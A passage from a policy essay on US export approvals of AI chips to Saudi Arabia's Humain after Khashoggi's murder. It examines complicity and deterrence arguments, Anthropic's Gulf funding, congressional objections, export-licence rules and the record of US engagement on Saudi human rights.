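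Other writers connected the killing to the AI deals. In May 2025, *Saudi Arabia has big AI ambitions* (johansen.se, 2025), a reposted commentary, contrasted Nvidia's first agreement with Humain with the kingdom's human rights record. In The Nation that November, Silverman (2025) described the Washington events as a celebration of AI and Saudi money that came with "murder apologia".

### Complicity

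Jarrar made the most sweeping accusation, that by defending the crown prince, Trump had made himself complicit in every execution and imprisonment the crown prince had ordered since the murder. Taken literally, this can't be right. In ordinary speech and in most criminal law, an accomplice helps with or encourages a particular crime, and excusing a crime afterwards is a different wrong. Saudi Arabia executed the journalist Turki al-Jasser five months before Trump spoke, and chips that arrived in December 2025 did not contribute to a killing in 2018.

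Proving complicity through the chips would require showing that a Saudi agency used them to find, jail or kill a particular person, and that the American officials or suppliers involved knew this was likely. No such case is public, but if one emerges, the suppliers will find it hard to claim they had no warning.

A looser version of the claim is that it's wrong to profit from dealing with killers, even if the deal doesn't help them do anything bad. This is a moral judgment, so records of how the Saudi government used the chips couldn't settle it. It would apply equally to deals outside AI, such as buying Saudi oil.

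### Legitimation

The legitimation claim is the best supported of the three, at least for the visit as a whole. Bloomberg called Trump's remarks a "sweeping official rehabilitation" in *Trump, Eyeing Deals, Says MBS ‘Knew Nothing’ About Khashoggi* (2025). In *MBS Wanted Status. Trump Wanted Deals*, an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, Leber (2025) judged that many of the agreements amounted to less than they seemed but that the crown prince's reputation had gained significantly. The chips fit the first part of that judgment well, since Washington had approved only a small fraction of the number Humain planned.

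According to L'Orient Today (2025), the Saudi daily Okaz wrote that the honour guard, cannon salute and flyover by American jets during the visit reflected the crown prince's status. Saudi newspapers have little freedom to write anything else, so this is better evidence of how the government wanted Saudis to see the visit than of what Saudis thought of it.

It is much harder to say how much the chips added. The crown prince also received a promise of F-35 fighter jets and the title of "major non-NATO ally". G42 got the same allowance as Humain, so the licence didn't especially favour the crown prince.

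Defenders of the deals can also reply that the crown prince's isolation had already ended. It was never complete. The heads of J.P. Morgan Chase, Ford and Uber pulled out of a Saudi investment forum after the killing, as a columnist in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) recalls. But Guyer (2024), in *Wall Street Embraces MBS's Money Man*, writes that business leaders who made a show of shunning the kingdom kept doing deals in private. The Biden administration imposed sanctions and visa bans in 2021, but not on the crown prince, and Biden greeted him with a fist bump the following year. A little over five years after the killing, Wingfield's *Middle East Money Is Back on the Table* described Silicon Valley's refusal of Saudi money as lasting "for a moment". In November 2024, Wall Street held a gala for the governor of PIF.

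The boycott had mostly ended by the first chip announcement in May 2025. The new development in November was that Trump declared the crown prince innocent at the White House. He could have approved the chips without saying that, and his statement probably did more for the crown prince's reputation than the licence did.

### Lost deterrence

Several press-freedom groups argued that the US response weakened deterrence against killing journalists. Freedom of the Press Foundation said that scolding the ABC reporter "signals to dictators everywhere that they can murder journalists with impunity". PEN America called it a chilling message that the United States would look the other way when that served the administration's interests. The Washington Post's editorial board wrote that other dictators had no doubt taken note, according to The Daily Beast (2025).

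CPJ's chief executive, Ginsberg, argues in *Trump Shrugged off Khashoggi’s Killing. This is a New Low* that when nobody holds the killers of journalists responsible, they learn that they can get away with it and continue. She notes that 2024 was the deadliest year for journalists in more than three decades of CPJ records.

That record is weak evidence about the Saudi deals, because 2024 came before all of them and Ginsberg herself blames Israel for more than 200 deaths in two years. Supporting the claim would require showing that the crown prince still faced consequences in 2025, that the deals reduced them, and that he or another ruler became more willing to kill as a result. The first is doubtful, given how far his isolation had already faded. The last may be impossible to measure, because governments rarely murder famous critics abroad, and a real increase in the risk might not be detectable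 for decades.

Impunity for killing journalists is also normal. The Irish Times (2025) cites UNESCO figures of more than 1,800 journalists killed between 2006 and 2025, with about 85% of the killings, or roughly 1,500, unresolved in the courts. A ruler who knew these figures would already expect to escape punishment, so one more example might change little. But very few of those killings led to a UN inquiry, a published US intelligence assessment and years of front-page coverage. If a ruler can escape punishment despite that much attention, the example may influence other rulers more than a typical unresolved killing would.

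The argument about deterrence doesn't require punishing the crown prince forever. A penalty that can never end gives him no reason to change, and Washington could have kept some of its force by trading the chips for Khashoggi's remains or the release of prisoners. The Commerce Department's published conditions deal only with security and reporting. (Whether the years of isolation had changed Saudi conduct is a separate question, with its own evidence.)

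### Is it inconsistent to object to AI chips?

The United States trades with many abusive governments, and some of Trump's harshest critics accept this. The Washington Post's *‘Things happen’* concedes that the country often advances its interests by "working with nasty people", but distinguishes reluctant dealings from Trump's performance. A New York Times editorial, reprinted as The San Juan Daily Star's *Trump’s fawning meeting with the Saudi prince was a disgrace* (2025), also accepts that geopolitics has long required allies who do terrible things. Anyone who takes this position could support a chip licence granted without flattering the prince. To oppose the licence itself, they would need a reason to treat chips differently from other trade.

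The best reason to see the chips as a reward is that the US government decides which foreign buyers get the most advanced processors, whereas anyone can buy oil on a world market. Each approval is therefore a favour the government could have withheld. But this reasoning applies at least as well to the F-35, which is a weapon, and a critic who objects to the chips as a reward but ignores the jets is hard to take seriously. DAWN avoids this problem because it objects to the whole relationship.

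The columnist Younge made a similar point about Trump's earlier remarks on Saudi Arabia, arguing that people should be as indignant at long-standing American policy as at the president who voiced it. That is a fair criticism of people who noticed the problem only under Trump. It gives them a reason to object to more of the US-Saudi relationship, and does little to defend the chip sales.

Another reply is that refusing the chips would hurt ordinary Saudis. The crown prince said in the Oval Office that his country is short of workers and needs computing power to keep its economy growing. If he is right, then without the chips, some people who had no part in the killing would lose jobs or miss out on better public services. But the harm would be much smaller than under general sanctions, because a shortage of AI processors doesn't make food or medicine scarce. It's also unclear how much of Humain's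 income would reach ordinary households.

### Anthropic and Gulf money

AI companies face the same question when Gulf governments offer to invest in them. The best documented case involves Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. In March 2024, CNBC reported that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi buyers for the stake in the company that the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX was selling. The reported reason was national security, so the refusal doesn't show that Anthropic wanted to punish anyone for Khashoggi's death.

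In July 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff in an internal message that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*, drawing on a copy obtained by WIRED, reports that he admitted this would "enrich dictators". He wrote that he was not thrilled about it, but that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on.

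Amodei directly answers the looser claim of complicity. He accepts that the money will benefit bad people but says that a company can't refuse every deal on that ground. According to WIRED, he still opposed large training clusters in the Middle East, because authoritarian governments could use control of the hardware to gain military power or leverage over democracies. By that reasoning, selling chips to Humain is more dangerous than letting a Saudi fund own shares.

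The reported passages of the memo name the Emirates and Qatar as possible investors. They don't appear to indicate whether the company still refused Saudi money, although a company willing to enrich dictators in the other two countries would need some further reason to refuse it.

Anthropic has since accepted Gulf investment. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund was a "significant" investor in its $13 billion funding round that September, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar’s $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025). The fund invested again in a $65 billion round in 2026, according to Zawya's *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round*. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, gained about $20 billion from Anthropic's stock market listing, according to Varghese's *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (2026). No Saudi state fund seems to have publicly invested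 in Anthropic.

Biddle (2026), in *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, accuses Anthropic of a double standard. In a May 2026 policy paper, the company argued that democracies must lead in AI but didn't mention that Abu Dhabi owns part of Anthropic. The criticism seems fair on disclosure, since Amodei had been much franker with his own staff.

Anthropic now has less control over who profits from its success. Its shares began trading in November 2026. Associated Press' *Anthropic surges in market debut after biggest IPO on record* (2026) describes the listing as the largest ever. PIF could presumably buy shares on the open market without Anthropic's permission. Anthropic can still decide whether to sell its models to Saudi agencies or run them in Saudi data centres.

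## What US lawmakers have objected to and what export licences require

Many members of Congress have objected to sending advanced AI chips to the Gulf. Most fear that the chips will help China, and few have emphasised how the Saudi government treats its own people. A licence that kept Chinese companies out of Humain's data centres would therefore satisfy most of these lawmakers, but it would not stop a Saudi security agency from using the same machines.

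### The senators' letter of May 2025

On 19 May 2025, days after Trump announced chip deals in Riyadh and Abu Dhabi, eight Democratic senators wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, urging them to reconsider. The signers included Elizabeth Warren and Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader. Human rights come up twice in the text published by Senate Democrats (2025). The senators warned that AI infrastructure can help people build bioweapons, carry out cyberattacks and "supercharge mass surveillance". They also asked for "important guardrails on human rights" in any deal, but did not specify any.

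The senators named no Saudi victim, didn't mention Khashoggi or Pegasus, and didn't connect the warning about surveillance to Saudi Arabia. They then said the Biden administration had required licences for such dangerous capabilities mainly to stop China from exploiting American technology.

The rest of the letter raises other objections. The senators pointed out that both Gulf states had worked with China's Huawei and held joint exercises with China's army, and they feared that the Chinese military could train models on Gulf machines. They complained that American start-ups would wait longer for scarce chips and that companies would move data centres abroad. They also wrote that Trump's wealth was growing after Saudi and Emirati funds bought his family's cryptocurrencies. Senate Democrats headlined the accompanying press release *Trump’s Middle East Chip Deals Are the Art of the Steal*,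 warning of China stealing American technology.

The senators may still have cared about Saudi dissidents. They were writing to two members of the cabinet that had just made the deals, and may have picked the arguments most likely to persuade them. But the emphasis made the letter easier to answer. According to The Media Line's *Senate Democrats Warn Against AI Chip Deals With Gulf States*, the Commerce and State Departments said there would be safeguards and that foreign data centres would need US-approved operators. Nvidia promised that data centres in the region would be "built securely on American technology". None of this limits what the Saudi government can do with the chips. A US-approved operator need not be American, and Humain operates its own cloud.

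### Reactions to the November 2025 approvals

When the Commerce Department approved chips for Humain and the Emirati company G42, Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called the decision "an extraordinary national security mistake" and demanded a briefing. His statement, published by the committee's Democrats as *Trump Administration's Decision to Authorize AI-Chip Exports to Saudi Arabia and UAE* (2025), is also entirely about China. China is the committee's focus, but he issued the statement two days after the crown prince's visit to the White House, when Khashoggi's murder was widely covered in the news.

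Few, if any, members of Congress appear to have publicly opposed the Humain approvals mainly because of Saudi repression. Lawmakers whose main concern is repression have mostly worked on export law in general. The most persistent of them is Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator from Oregon.

Wyden helped write a 2022 law that lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restrict American support for foreign civilian police and intelligence agencies. Before that, BIS could restrict support only for military intelligence. The law followed a Reuters investigation into former US intelligence operatives whom the United Arab Emirates had hired to hack its enemies. BIS proposed rules to implement the law in July 2024. CyberScoop's *Senator calls on Commerce to tighten proposed rules* reported that they would have covered the security agencies of 23 countries and the intelligence agencies of 45. Wyden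 objected that the security list left out "many other severely repressive regimes", including Saudi Arabia. He didn't name Saudi Arabia among the countries missing from the intelligence list, so the rules would probably have covered Saudi intelligence agencies but not the Saudi police.

BIS still hadn't finished the rules two years later. In August 2026 three Democrats and three Republicans, including Senator John Cornyn and Representative Michael McCaul, asked Lutnick to complete them. In the letter, published by Senator Wyden's office (2026), they proposed a "trusted countries list" of states that respect human rights and don't spy on the United States. Americans would need a licence to do business with the intelligence and security agencies of any country not on the list. They did not mention Saudi Arabia, but BIS would have trouble including it, given what Saudi agents did at Twitter's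 offices in San Francisco.

This proposal addresses the rights groups' fears more directly than any other from Congress. It would cover services as well as goods, so an American engineer would need permission to help a Saudi security agency connect its databases. The lawmakers write that intelligence agencies in many countries can still legally hire American consultants and buy advanced American AI technology. This is less true of the chips, which need a licence if the buyer is in Saudi Arabia. Industry groups objected in 2024 that the agencies would buy from foreign competitors instead.

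### Human rights in export law

American export law already has a human rights test, which first applied to "crime control" items, a category of police equipment that includes water cannons. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed the test in October 2020, and its wording matters a good deal for Saudi Arabia.

Until 2020, BIS looked favourably on applications to export crime-control items unless there was civil disorder in the destination country or evidence that its government might have violated human rights. BIS's *Amendment to Licensing Policy for Items Controlled for Crime Control Reasons* (2020) replaced the second exception with a risk that someone will use the items themselves to violate human rights. *Human Rights Now Part of US Export Licensing Review*, an analysis by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, points out that BIS no longer needs evidence of past violations, which makes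 it easier to refuse a licence.

The change could also make exports to a country like Saudi Arabia easier to approve. The kingdom's human rights record would have met the old test regardless of the product. Under the new test, an exporter can concede that record and still argue that a particular shipment will be used harmlessly.

The 2020 amendment also extended the test to almost every other item that needs a licence, if the buyer could use it "specifically to violate or abuse human rights". The test can therefore apply to AI chips that need a licence, even though the Bureau of Industry and Security controls them for "regional stability" rather than crime control. The human rights clause was still in force in February 2026, according to a copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile.

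The clause is about what the buyer could do with the item, so "specifically" seems to refer to the buyer's use rather than the chip's design. An interior ministry could use a cluster specifically to search dissidents' messages. An exporter could still argue for the narrower reading, because Nvidia's chips aren't designed for repression and BIS's own examples in 2020 were telecommunications, information security and sensors.

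Even so, the clause is fairly weak. It sets out what BIS should consider before a shipment, but it neither requires a refusal nor limits what the buyer does afterwards. BIS doesn't publish its reasoning on individual licences, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone at the agency raised human rights when Humain applied. The clause also applies only where a licence is required.

Senators Welch and Wyden (2024), in *Letter from Senators Welch and Wyden to GAO on AI Export Controls*, asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, whether agencies can track how foreign security services use American AI as the technology changes. They mentioned surveillance and censorship, and asked when an agency might revoke a licence. These are also the right questions to ask about Humain, because a buyer's promises matter less if nobody would check them or act on a breach.

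GAO has found a related weakness in how the government reviews licence applications. The Commerce Department issues the licences, but the Departments of State, Defense and Energy also review the applications, and GAO recommended that Commerce help them get all the relevant information on each one. Commerce told GAO in December 2025 that it didn't plan to respond further to the recommendations. If the State Department's human rights staff see only part of an application, they may miss a reason to object.

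### Why Saudi Arabia needs a licence for AI chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security sorts countries into groups with different rules. Group D is for countries that raise particular concerns, with a numbered column for each concern. D:1 is for national security, D:3 for chemical and biological weapons, D:4 for missile technology, and D:5 for countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The bureau's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* puts Saudi Arabia in D:3 and D:4.

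The US requires a licence to export advanced AI chips to countries in groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, unless they also belong to a favoured group, A:5 or A:6. Saudi Arabia is covered because BIS lists it in D:4 as a missile concern, and the lists have no category for countries that jail or kill their critics.

The licence requirement dates from 2023. The United States had restricted chip exports to China the year before, but Chinese companies could get around the restrictions by buying through other countries. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes how an October 2023 rule kept the restrictions on China and added measures to prevent this. From then on, companies had to apply for permission case by case to ship advanced chips to Saudi Arabia.

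In January 2025, just before leaving office, the Biden administration issued a much broader regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026), it required a licence to export the most advanced chips anywhere in the world, with easier terms for some countries. Saudi Arabia and the Emirates would have faced limits on how many chips they could import. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*.

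On 13 May, the day Trump and the crown prince were promoting their investment deals in Riyadh, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. Chip exports to Saudi Arabia still needed licences, because BIS kept enforcing the existing requirement for countries in the D groups, which include the kingdom. But Saudi Arabia no longer had the prospect of a fixed limit on the number of chips, and the two governments were left to negotiate it.

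A year later, GAO decided that this announcement counted as a rule under the Congressional Review Act, a law that lets Congress vote down new regulations. Warren entered the decision in the Congressional Record (2026). The law firm Pillsbury concluded that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect. The dispute mattered less to Humain, which needed a licence either way, than to exporters in countries that had been exempt before.

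### The conditions on Humain's chips

In October 2025, before Humain got its approval, its chief executive, Tareq Amin, said the company had given American officials detailed guarantees. The one he described was a promise never to buy equipment from Huawei, according to Bloomberg's *Saudi AI Chief Vows to Avoid Huawei Tech* (2025). That promise addresses one of the senators' main complaints, but it would not stop the Saudi government from reading people's messages.

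The approval was part of a wider agreement on AI between the two governments. Bloomberg's *US Plans to Approve Sale of Chips to Saudi AI Venture Humain* (2025) reported that the US would look favourably on a negotiated volume of chips under this agreement. The Commerce Department announced the decision on 19 November and said the approvals for Humain and G42 depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". It added that BIS "is engaging with the companies regarding these requirements", which suggests that officials hadn't yet settled all the details. The first chips reached Humain about six weeks later.

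The department didn't publish the requirements. "Security" probably covers theft and diversion, which means passing the chips, or remote access to them, to someone the licence doesn't allow. "Reporting" could mean anything from counting the chips to naming every cloud tenant. If Humain has to name its tenants, BIS may already know whether they include a Saudi security agency.

No published condition restricts what the Saudi government may do with the chips to people in Saudi Arabia. There could be one in the licence itself. The department has said a good deal about security, however, and a human rights condition would have given it an easy answer to the critics, so its silence suggests that there isn't one. (Then again, the Saudi government might have accepted such a condition only if it stayed private.)

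Rented computing may be the largest gap in export licensing. Export licences were designed for physical goods, and a ministry that rents time on Humain's machines doesn't receive any chips. Unless the unpublished conditions cover renting, a Saudi agency could probably use American chips through Humain without US approval.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

American officials had the same worry about Chinese tenants, and in that case they acted. The Bureau of Industry and Security set out a new rule in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the rule came out during a scandal over Megaspeed, a Chinese company that had made $12 billion in deals with Nvidia for chips, some of which may have gone to China.

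Under the rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data centre anywhere in the world that provides a "significant" amount of computing power to companies based in Macau or a D:5 country such as China. This applies whether those companies rent directly or through a middleman. If a data centre takes on such customers after the chips arrive, it must get a licence then. Centres that already had such customers must get one within 90 days to keep serving them.

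Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of total processing performance. That measure is roughly a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, manages about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

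990 × 16 = 15,840 units per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 = about 760 chips

It would take fewer of the newer chips that Humain is buying.

The rule changes less for Saudi Arabia than the headlines suggested. The kingdom is not in D:5, nor is it one of the five countries, including Malaysia and Brazil, for which BIS added a licence requirement because of the risk of diversion. BIS also formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule and, according to Morrison Foerster, restored the older licence requirement for the D groups. Saudi buyers therefore still need licences, and the requirement now has a firmer legal basis.

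Humain will now have to find out which companies rent its machines and who owns those companies. This could be difficult at the planned Together AI site, where the tenants would be another company's customers from around the world.

The harms the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists as ones it wants to prevent include better weapons, cyber-espionage and "weaponized disinformation", all as threats to the United States. The list doesn't include a government's surveillance of its own citizens. The agency's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the aim as stopping foreign companies from using rented machines to get around the existing restrictions.

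The rule weakens one possible excuse for leaving human rights out of the licences, that the United States can't control who uses a chip once it is in a foreign data centre. BIS now claims the power to control use by Chinese tenants, including those who arrive years after the chips. It could write a similar rule requiring a licence before a foreign data centre serves an interior ministry.

Such a rule would need a much lower threshold, because BIS set this one with training advanced models in mind, and surveillance can take far less computing power. Under the earlier assumptions, 81 modern chips could read every text message sent in Saudi Arabia.

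BIS never enforced its planned export control on model weights (the trained parameters of an AI model), and it dropped the control when it rescinded the Diffusion Rule. xAI intends to deploy its Grok models across Saudi Arabia, and there is now no specific export control on advanced model weights that would require the company to get a licence first.

### The Emirates' easier access

Until July 2026 the United Arab Emirates was in the same two D columns as Saudi Arabia. BIS then removed it from both and moved it to the favoured group A:5, under the rule *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026). Emirati government agencies and companies approved by BIS can now buy advanced chips without a licence. The approved companies include G42, its affiliate Core42, and American firms such as Amazon and xAI, according to *US makes it easier to export Nvidia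 AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026). The two Emirati companies must become American companies by 6 April 2027 or apply again to keep their status.

The access given to government agencies matters most for human rights. BIS applies its human rights clause when it reviews a licence application, so when an Emirati agency buys chips without needing a licence, nobody at BIS has to consider whether the agency might use them against dissidents. The rule also makes a licence exception available for some crime-control items, the category the human rights test was created for. Other restrictions on particular users and uses still apply, but the six lawmakers complained in August that those restrictions leave out most civilian intelligence agencies.

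BIS justified the change by citing military cooperation against Iran, Emirati investment in the United States, and the UAE's own export controls. It didn't discuss how the Emirati authorities treat their critics, although Emirati hacking had prompted the 2022 law on foreign intelligence agencies.

Saudi Arabia doesn't have this status. If it received the same terms, Saudi ministries could import chips directly, with no human rights review. Humain might not benefit automatically, because the Emirati exemption for government agencies excludes state-owned companies. BIS would have to approve Humain by name, as it did G42.

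### Bills and resolutions

Congress could change these rules, and several proposals are pending. Warren's staff described three bills in the Senate Banking Committee's *Senator Warren Statement on Trump Administration's Removing Export Controls on AI Chips* (2026), published the day the Emirates got its new status. The committee's *Warren, Van Hollen, Kim, and Slotkin Push for Vote on Senate Floor* (2026) covers a fourth measure, a resolution on the Emirati chip sales.

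| Measure | What it would do | Main concern | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Give American buyers first priority before chips go to China and other countries of concern | Supply, China | Senate passed an early version in October 2025 within the defence bill; sponsors introduced a separate bill that November |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Keep advanced chips from serving China's military and surveillance apparatus | China | Introduced |
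| Chip Security Act | Make the Commerce Department require security mechanisms for chips | Diversion | Introduced |
| Senate Resolution 598 | Condemn the sale of chips to the Emirates and call for its reversal | Corruption, China | Sponsors asked for a vote in February 2026 |

None of the three bills appears to have become law by early December 2026, and the Senate doesn't seem to have adopted the resolution. Republican Jim Banks is a sponsor of two of the bills alongside Warren, and Republican Tom Cotton is a sponsor of the third, which suggests that concern about China can bring the parties together on chips.

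The resolution followed reports that an Abu Dhabi royal had agreed to buy 49% of the Trump family's cryptocurrency company four days before the inauguration. It doesn't cover Humain's approval, which the Commerce Department announced in the same statement as G42's. Warren's summaries of the bills don't mention Saudi Arabia either, though they give the Emirates as an example of a country of concern.

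Warren's staff say the bills would affect where chips go and who gets them first. In their description, the only surveillance mentioned is China's. A Saudi ministry that rented properly licensed chips from Humain to search its citizens' messages would not violate any of the bills. The rules that Wyden and his five colleagues asked for in August would come closer to stopping Americans from helping such a ministry. BIS could issue those rules without a vote in Congress, which gave it the authority in 2022.

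## The case for engagement and its record

Most supporters of the chip deals don't answer the human rights objection. They say the deals will earn money for American companies and keep Saudi Arabia from depending on Chinese technology. A smaller group thinks closer ties could also lead the Saudi government to treat people better.

Supporters of engagement have a fairly strong case. Saudi Arabia has the money, land and energy to build data centres whatever Washington decides. If it fills them with American chips, it will need American permission for each new generation, and American companies will have staff and contracts in the country. Washington would have no say over data centres that used Chinese chips, and the supplier would be unlikely to ask about political prisoners. The data centres are also part of an economic programme that has already given Saudi women more freedom, and they could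 bring ordinary Saudis better services in Arabic.

The case for engagement rests on four claims: that supplying chips gives the United States influence, that refusing would give the market to China, that economic opening goes with social reform, and that Saudis benefit from AI services. The first two claims are in tension. Threatening to withhold Nvidia's chips gives the United States influence only if Huawei could not easily replace them, but in that case refusing to supply them would not give China much of the market.

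### Who argues for the deals, and on what grounds

The Trump administration argues mainly from American interests. *Saudi Arabia wants to build its post-oil future* (Goldman, 2025) quotes the White House calling the May 2025 agreements "historic and transformative for both countries". In his speech in Riyadh that day, Trump praised the kingdom's transformation and said it had not come from Westerners lecturing people on how to live. An administration with this view is unlikely to use chips to change how Saudi Arabia treats its critics.

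The companies also argue that engagement gives America an advantage, and they have money at stake. OpenAI, which was looking for rich investors at the time, told policymakers in January 2025 that Gulf capital would flow to China if American AI projects didn't take it. Nvidia, which sells the chips, lobbied hard for looser export controls. Its credibility on China has since suffered. Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, the company at the centre of the chip diversion scandal.

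Policy institutes mostly discuss strategy. Mohammed Soliman, in a January 2026 memo for the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, welcomes the approvals because they give American cloud companies a base for serving Asia and Africa and help the United States outbuild China. He considers 35,000 chips modest, since a gigawatt of computing takes roughly 500,000, but thinks the approval creates a legal route for much larger sales. The memo contains no human rights argument. Soliman wants the Commerce Department to publish its security requirements so that investors know what to expect. Publication would also let critics see whether the requirements cover surveillance.

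The Washington Institute's *Semiconductors, AI, and the Gulf* (November 2024) similarly warns that an overly protective policy could drive Gulf states to America's adversaries. Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security came closer to a human rights argument when she told Goldman that partnerships could bring Gulf states "closer into the democratic orbit". But she opposed giving them unrestricted access, and feared that Washington would trade away its leverage for short-term deals.

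President Biden made a fuller human rights case for engagement before the chip deals existed. Ahead of his July 2022 trip to Saudi Arabia, he wrote that he had wanted to reorient the relationship without breaking it, and cited the kingdom's release of American citizens from detention.

### How selling chips could create influence

Export licences give Washington repeated chances to bargain. Soliman notes that advanced chips stay at peak performance only briefly before a new generation arrives. A buyer that wants to stay competitive therefore has to keep buying, and Washington can set new conditions each time.

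The best evidence that engagement works is Humain's promise, before it got its licence, never to buy Huawei equipment. The same bargaining could in principle have freed prisoners, but there is no public sign that American officials asked for that in the chip talks. So the promise, though good evidence that Washington had influence, does little to show that Saudi dissidents gained from it.

Engagement can also give Saudi Arabia influence over the United States. The political scientist Andrew Leber told Goldman that the Saudi government hopes to embed itself so deeply in Silicon Valley's supply chain that countries like the United States come to depend on it. Trump arrived in Riyadh in 2025 hoping to raise a Saudi investment pledge from $600 billion to $1 trillion, which put him in a weak position to make unwelcome demands. An American AI company with half its computing power in the kingdom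 might also lobby against such demands.

### What earlier American pressure achieved

Since 2018 the United States has tried sanctions, arms limits, a presidential visit and a threatened review of military aid. They are the closest thing to a test of the claim about US influence, although none involved AI chips.

After Saudi agents killed Khashoggi in October 2018, American officials and members of Congress demanded a truthful account and punishment for those responsible. The Treasury sanctioned 17 Saudis, and the Senate passed a resolution holding the crown prince responsible. The Saudi government stopped denying the killing, dismissed two senior officials and put 11 people on trial, but it protected the most senior suspects. Foreign pressure very probably produced the admission. It is impossible to say how much of that pressure was American, because Turkish officials were leaking evidence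 and foreign executives were cancelling trips at the same time. No comparable Saudi killing abroad seems to have come to light since, but such killings were also rare before 2018.

Trump refused to go further, arguing in November 2018 that cancelling Saudi arms contracts would only benefit Russia and China, much as his officials now argue about chips. In 2019 he vetoed Congress's attempts to end American support for the war in Yemen and to block arms sales.

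The most suggestive case of pressure helping a prisoner is that of Loujain al-Hathloul, who had campaigned for women's right to drive and had been detained since May 2018. Biden had promised a tougher policy towards Saudi Arabia, and his advisers had criticised her treatment. In December 2020, after his election, a Saudi court sentenced her to nearly six years but suspended enough of the term for her to leave prison within months. She was released on 10 February 2021, three weeks after he took office, but was banned from travelling. The timing is consistent with Saudi Arabia wanting to remove a source of friction before dealing with Biden, but Saudi officials have never confirmed this, and European governments had also been pressing for her release.

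In February 2021 Biden ended American support for offensive operations in Yemen, including relevant arms sales, to help stop the war. Saudi-led aircraft kept bombing until a truce in April 2022, with some of the deadliest strikes that January. The State Department resumed sales in August 2024, and officials pointed out that Saudi Arabia had carried out no air strikes in Yemen since the truce. By then the kingdom had done most of what Biden asked. But it also had strong reasons of its own to stop, since the war was at a stalemate and Houthi missiles were hitting its oil facilities. The American limits may have sped up a decision that the crown prince was already inclined to make.

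The US limits on weapons sales had no visible effect on abuses they did not cover. Human Rights Watch reported in 2023 that Saudi border guards had killed hundreds of Ethiopian migrants near the Yemeni border, some of them during the truce in Yemen. The United States had not made its weapons sales depend on how Saudi courts treated critics, and the courts imposed some of their longest sentences for online speech while the limits were in force.

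When Biden visited Saudi Arabia in July 2022, he wanted more oil and better Saudi relations with Israel, and he said he had also raised Khashoggi's murder with the crown prince. Saudi Arabia opened its airspace to Israeli airlines. OPEC+, which Saudi Arabia leads, raised oil output slightly, then in October announced a cut of two million barrels a day. On 9 August, 25 days after Biden arrived, an appeal court raised Salma al-Shehab's sentence from six years to 34. The visit probably didn't cause the longer sentence, since her appeal was already under way, but it is hard to argue that the visit made the courts more lenient.

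In March 2023 Senators Chris Murphy, a Democrat, and Mike Lee, a Republican, proposed a resolution under a provision of the Foreign Assistance Act to seek a report on Saudi Arabia's human rights record. Reuters' *US senators adopt new strategy to push Saudi Arabia on human rights* reported that the move could lead to a reassessment of security assistance. If the Senate had adopted the resolution, the administration would have had 30 days to submit the report, or the assistance would have stopped. The Senate doesn't appear to have voted on it before that Congress ended. The resolution is a poor test of whether pressure works because the kingdom never faced the penalty.

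Saad Almadi, a Saudi-American retiree serving a long sentence for critical tweets, left prison that month, within days of the resolution's introduction, but the State Department had already been working on his case for months. Saudi authorities did not let him fly home until November 2025, the week the crown prince visited the White House. His family thanked Trump's administration. His return is probably the best human rights result that supporters of engagement can claim from that week. But Almadi was an American citizen, and the US government works much harder for its own citizens than for Saudis.

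The record suggests that the United States does best when it asks for something specific, such as a prisoner's release or an end to air strikes, that the Saudi leadership can grant without giving up much. This is only a tendency in a handful of cases, and officials may choose requests they expect to succeed. It gives some support to selling chips in exchange for the release of named prisoners, but little to the idea that a sale alone will improve Saudi conduct.

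### Social reform and repression

Saudi officials answer criticism of their record by pointing to how much daily life has changed. Women have been allowed to drive since June 2018, and since August 2019 those over 21 have been able to get a passport and travel without a male guardian's consent. Women's participation in the workforce rose from under 20% in 2017 to around 35% in the mid-2020s. These are large gains in personal freedom, and accounts of Saudi Arabia that cover only its prisons omit them.

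The link to the economy is plausible for some reforms. A government trying to depend less on oil needs more workers, and letting women drive makes it easier for them to take jobs. It doesn't have the same economic need for an independent press. The 2022 family law also kept much of the male guardianship system, including a guardian's role in a woman's marriage.

The table lists some of the main reforms and releases alongside each year's repression. Amnesty International compiled the execution totals up to 2023. Later totals come from ADHRB's *Executions in Saudi Arabia* (2026), Human Rights Watch and AFP's *Arabia Saudita ejecuta a dos hombres por “terrorismo”* (2026).

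| Year | Executions | Reform or release | Repression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 149 | Women start driving | Arrests of women who had campaigned to drive; Khashoggi's killing |
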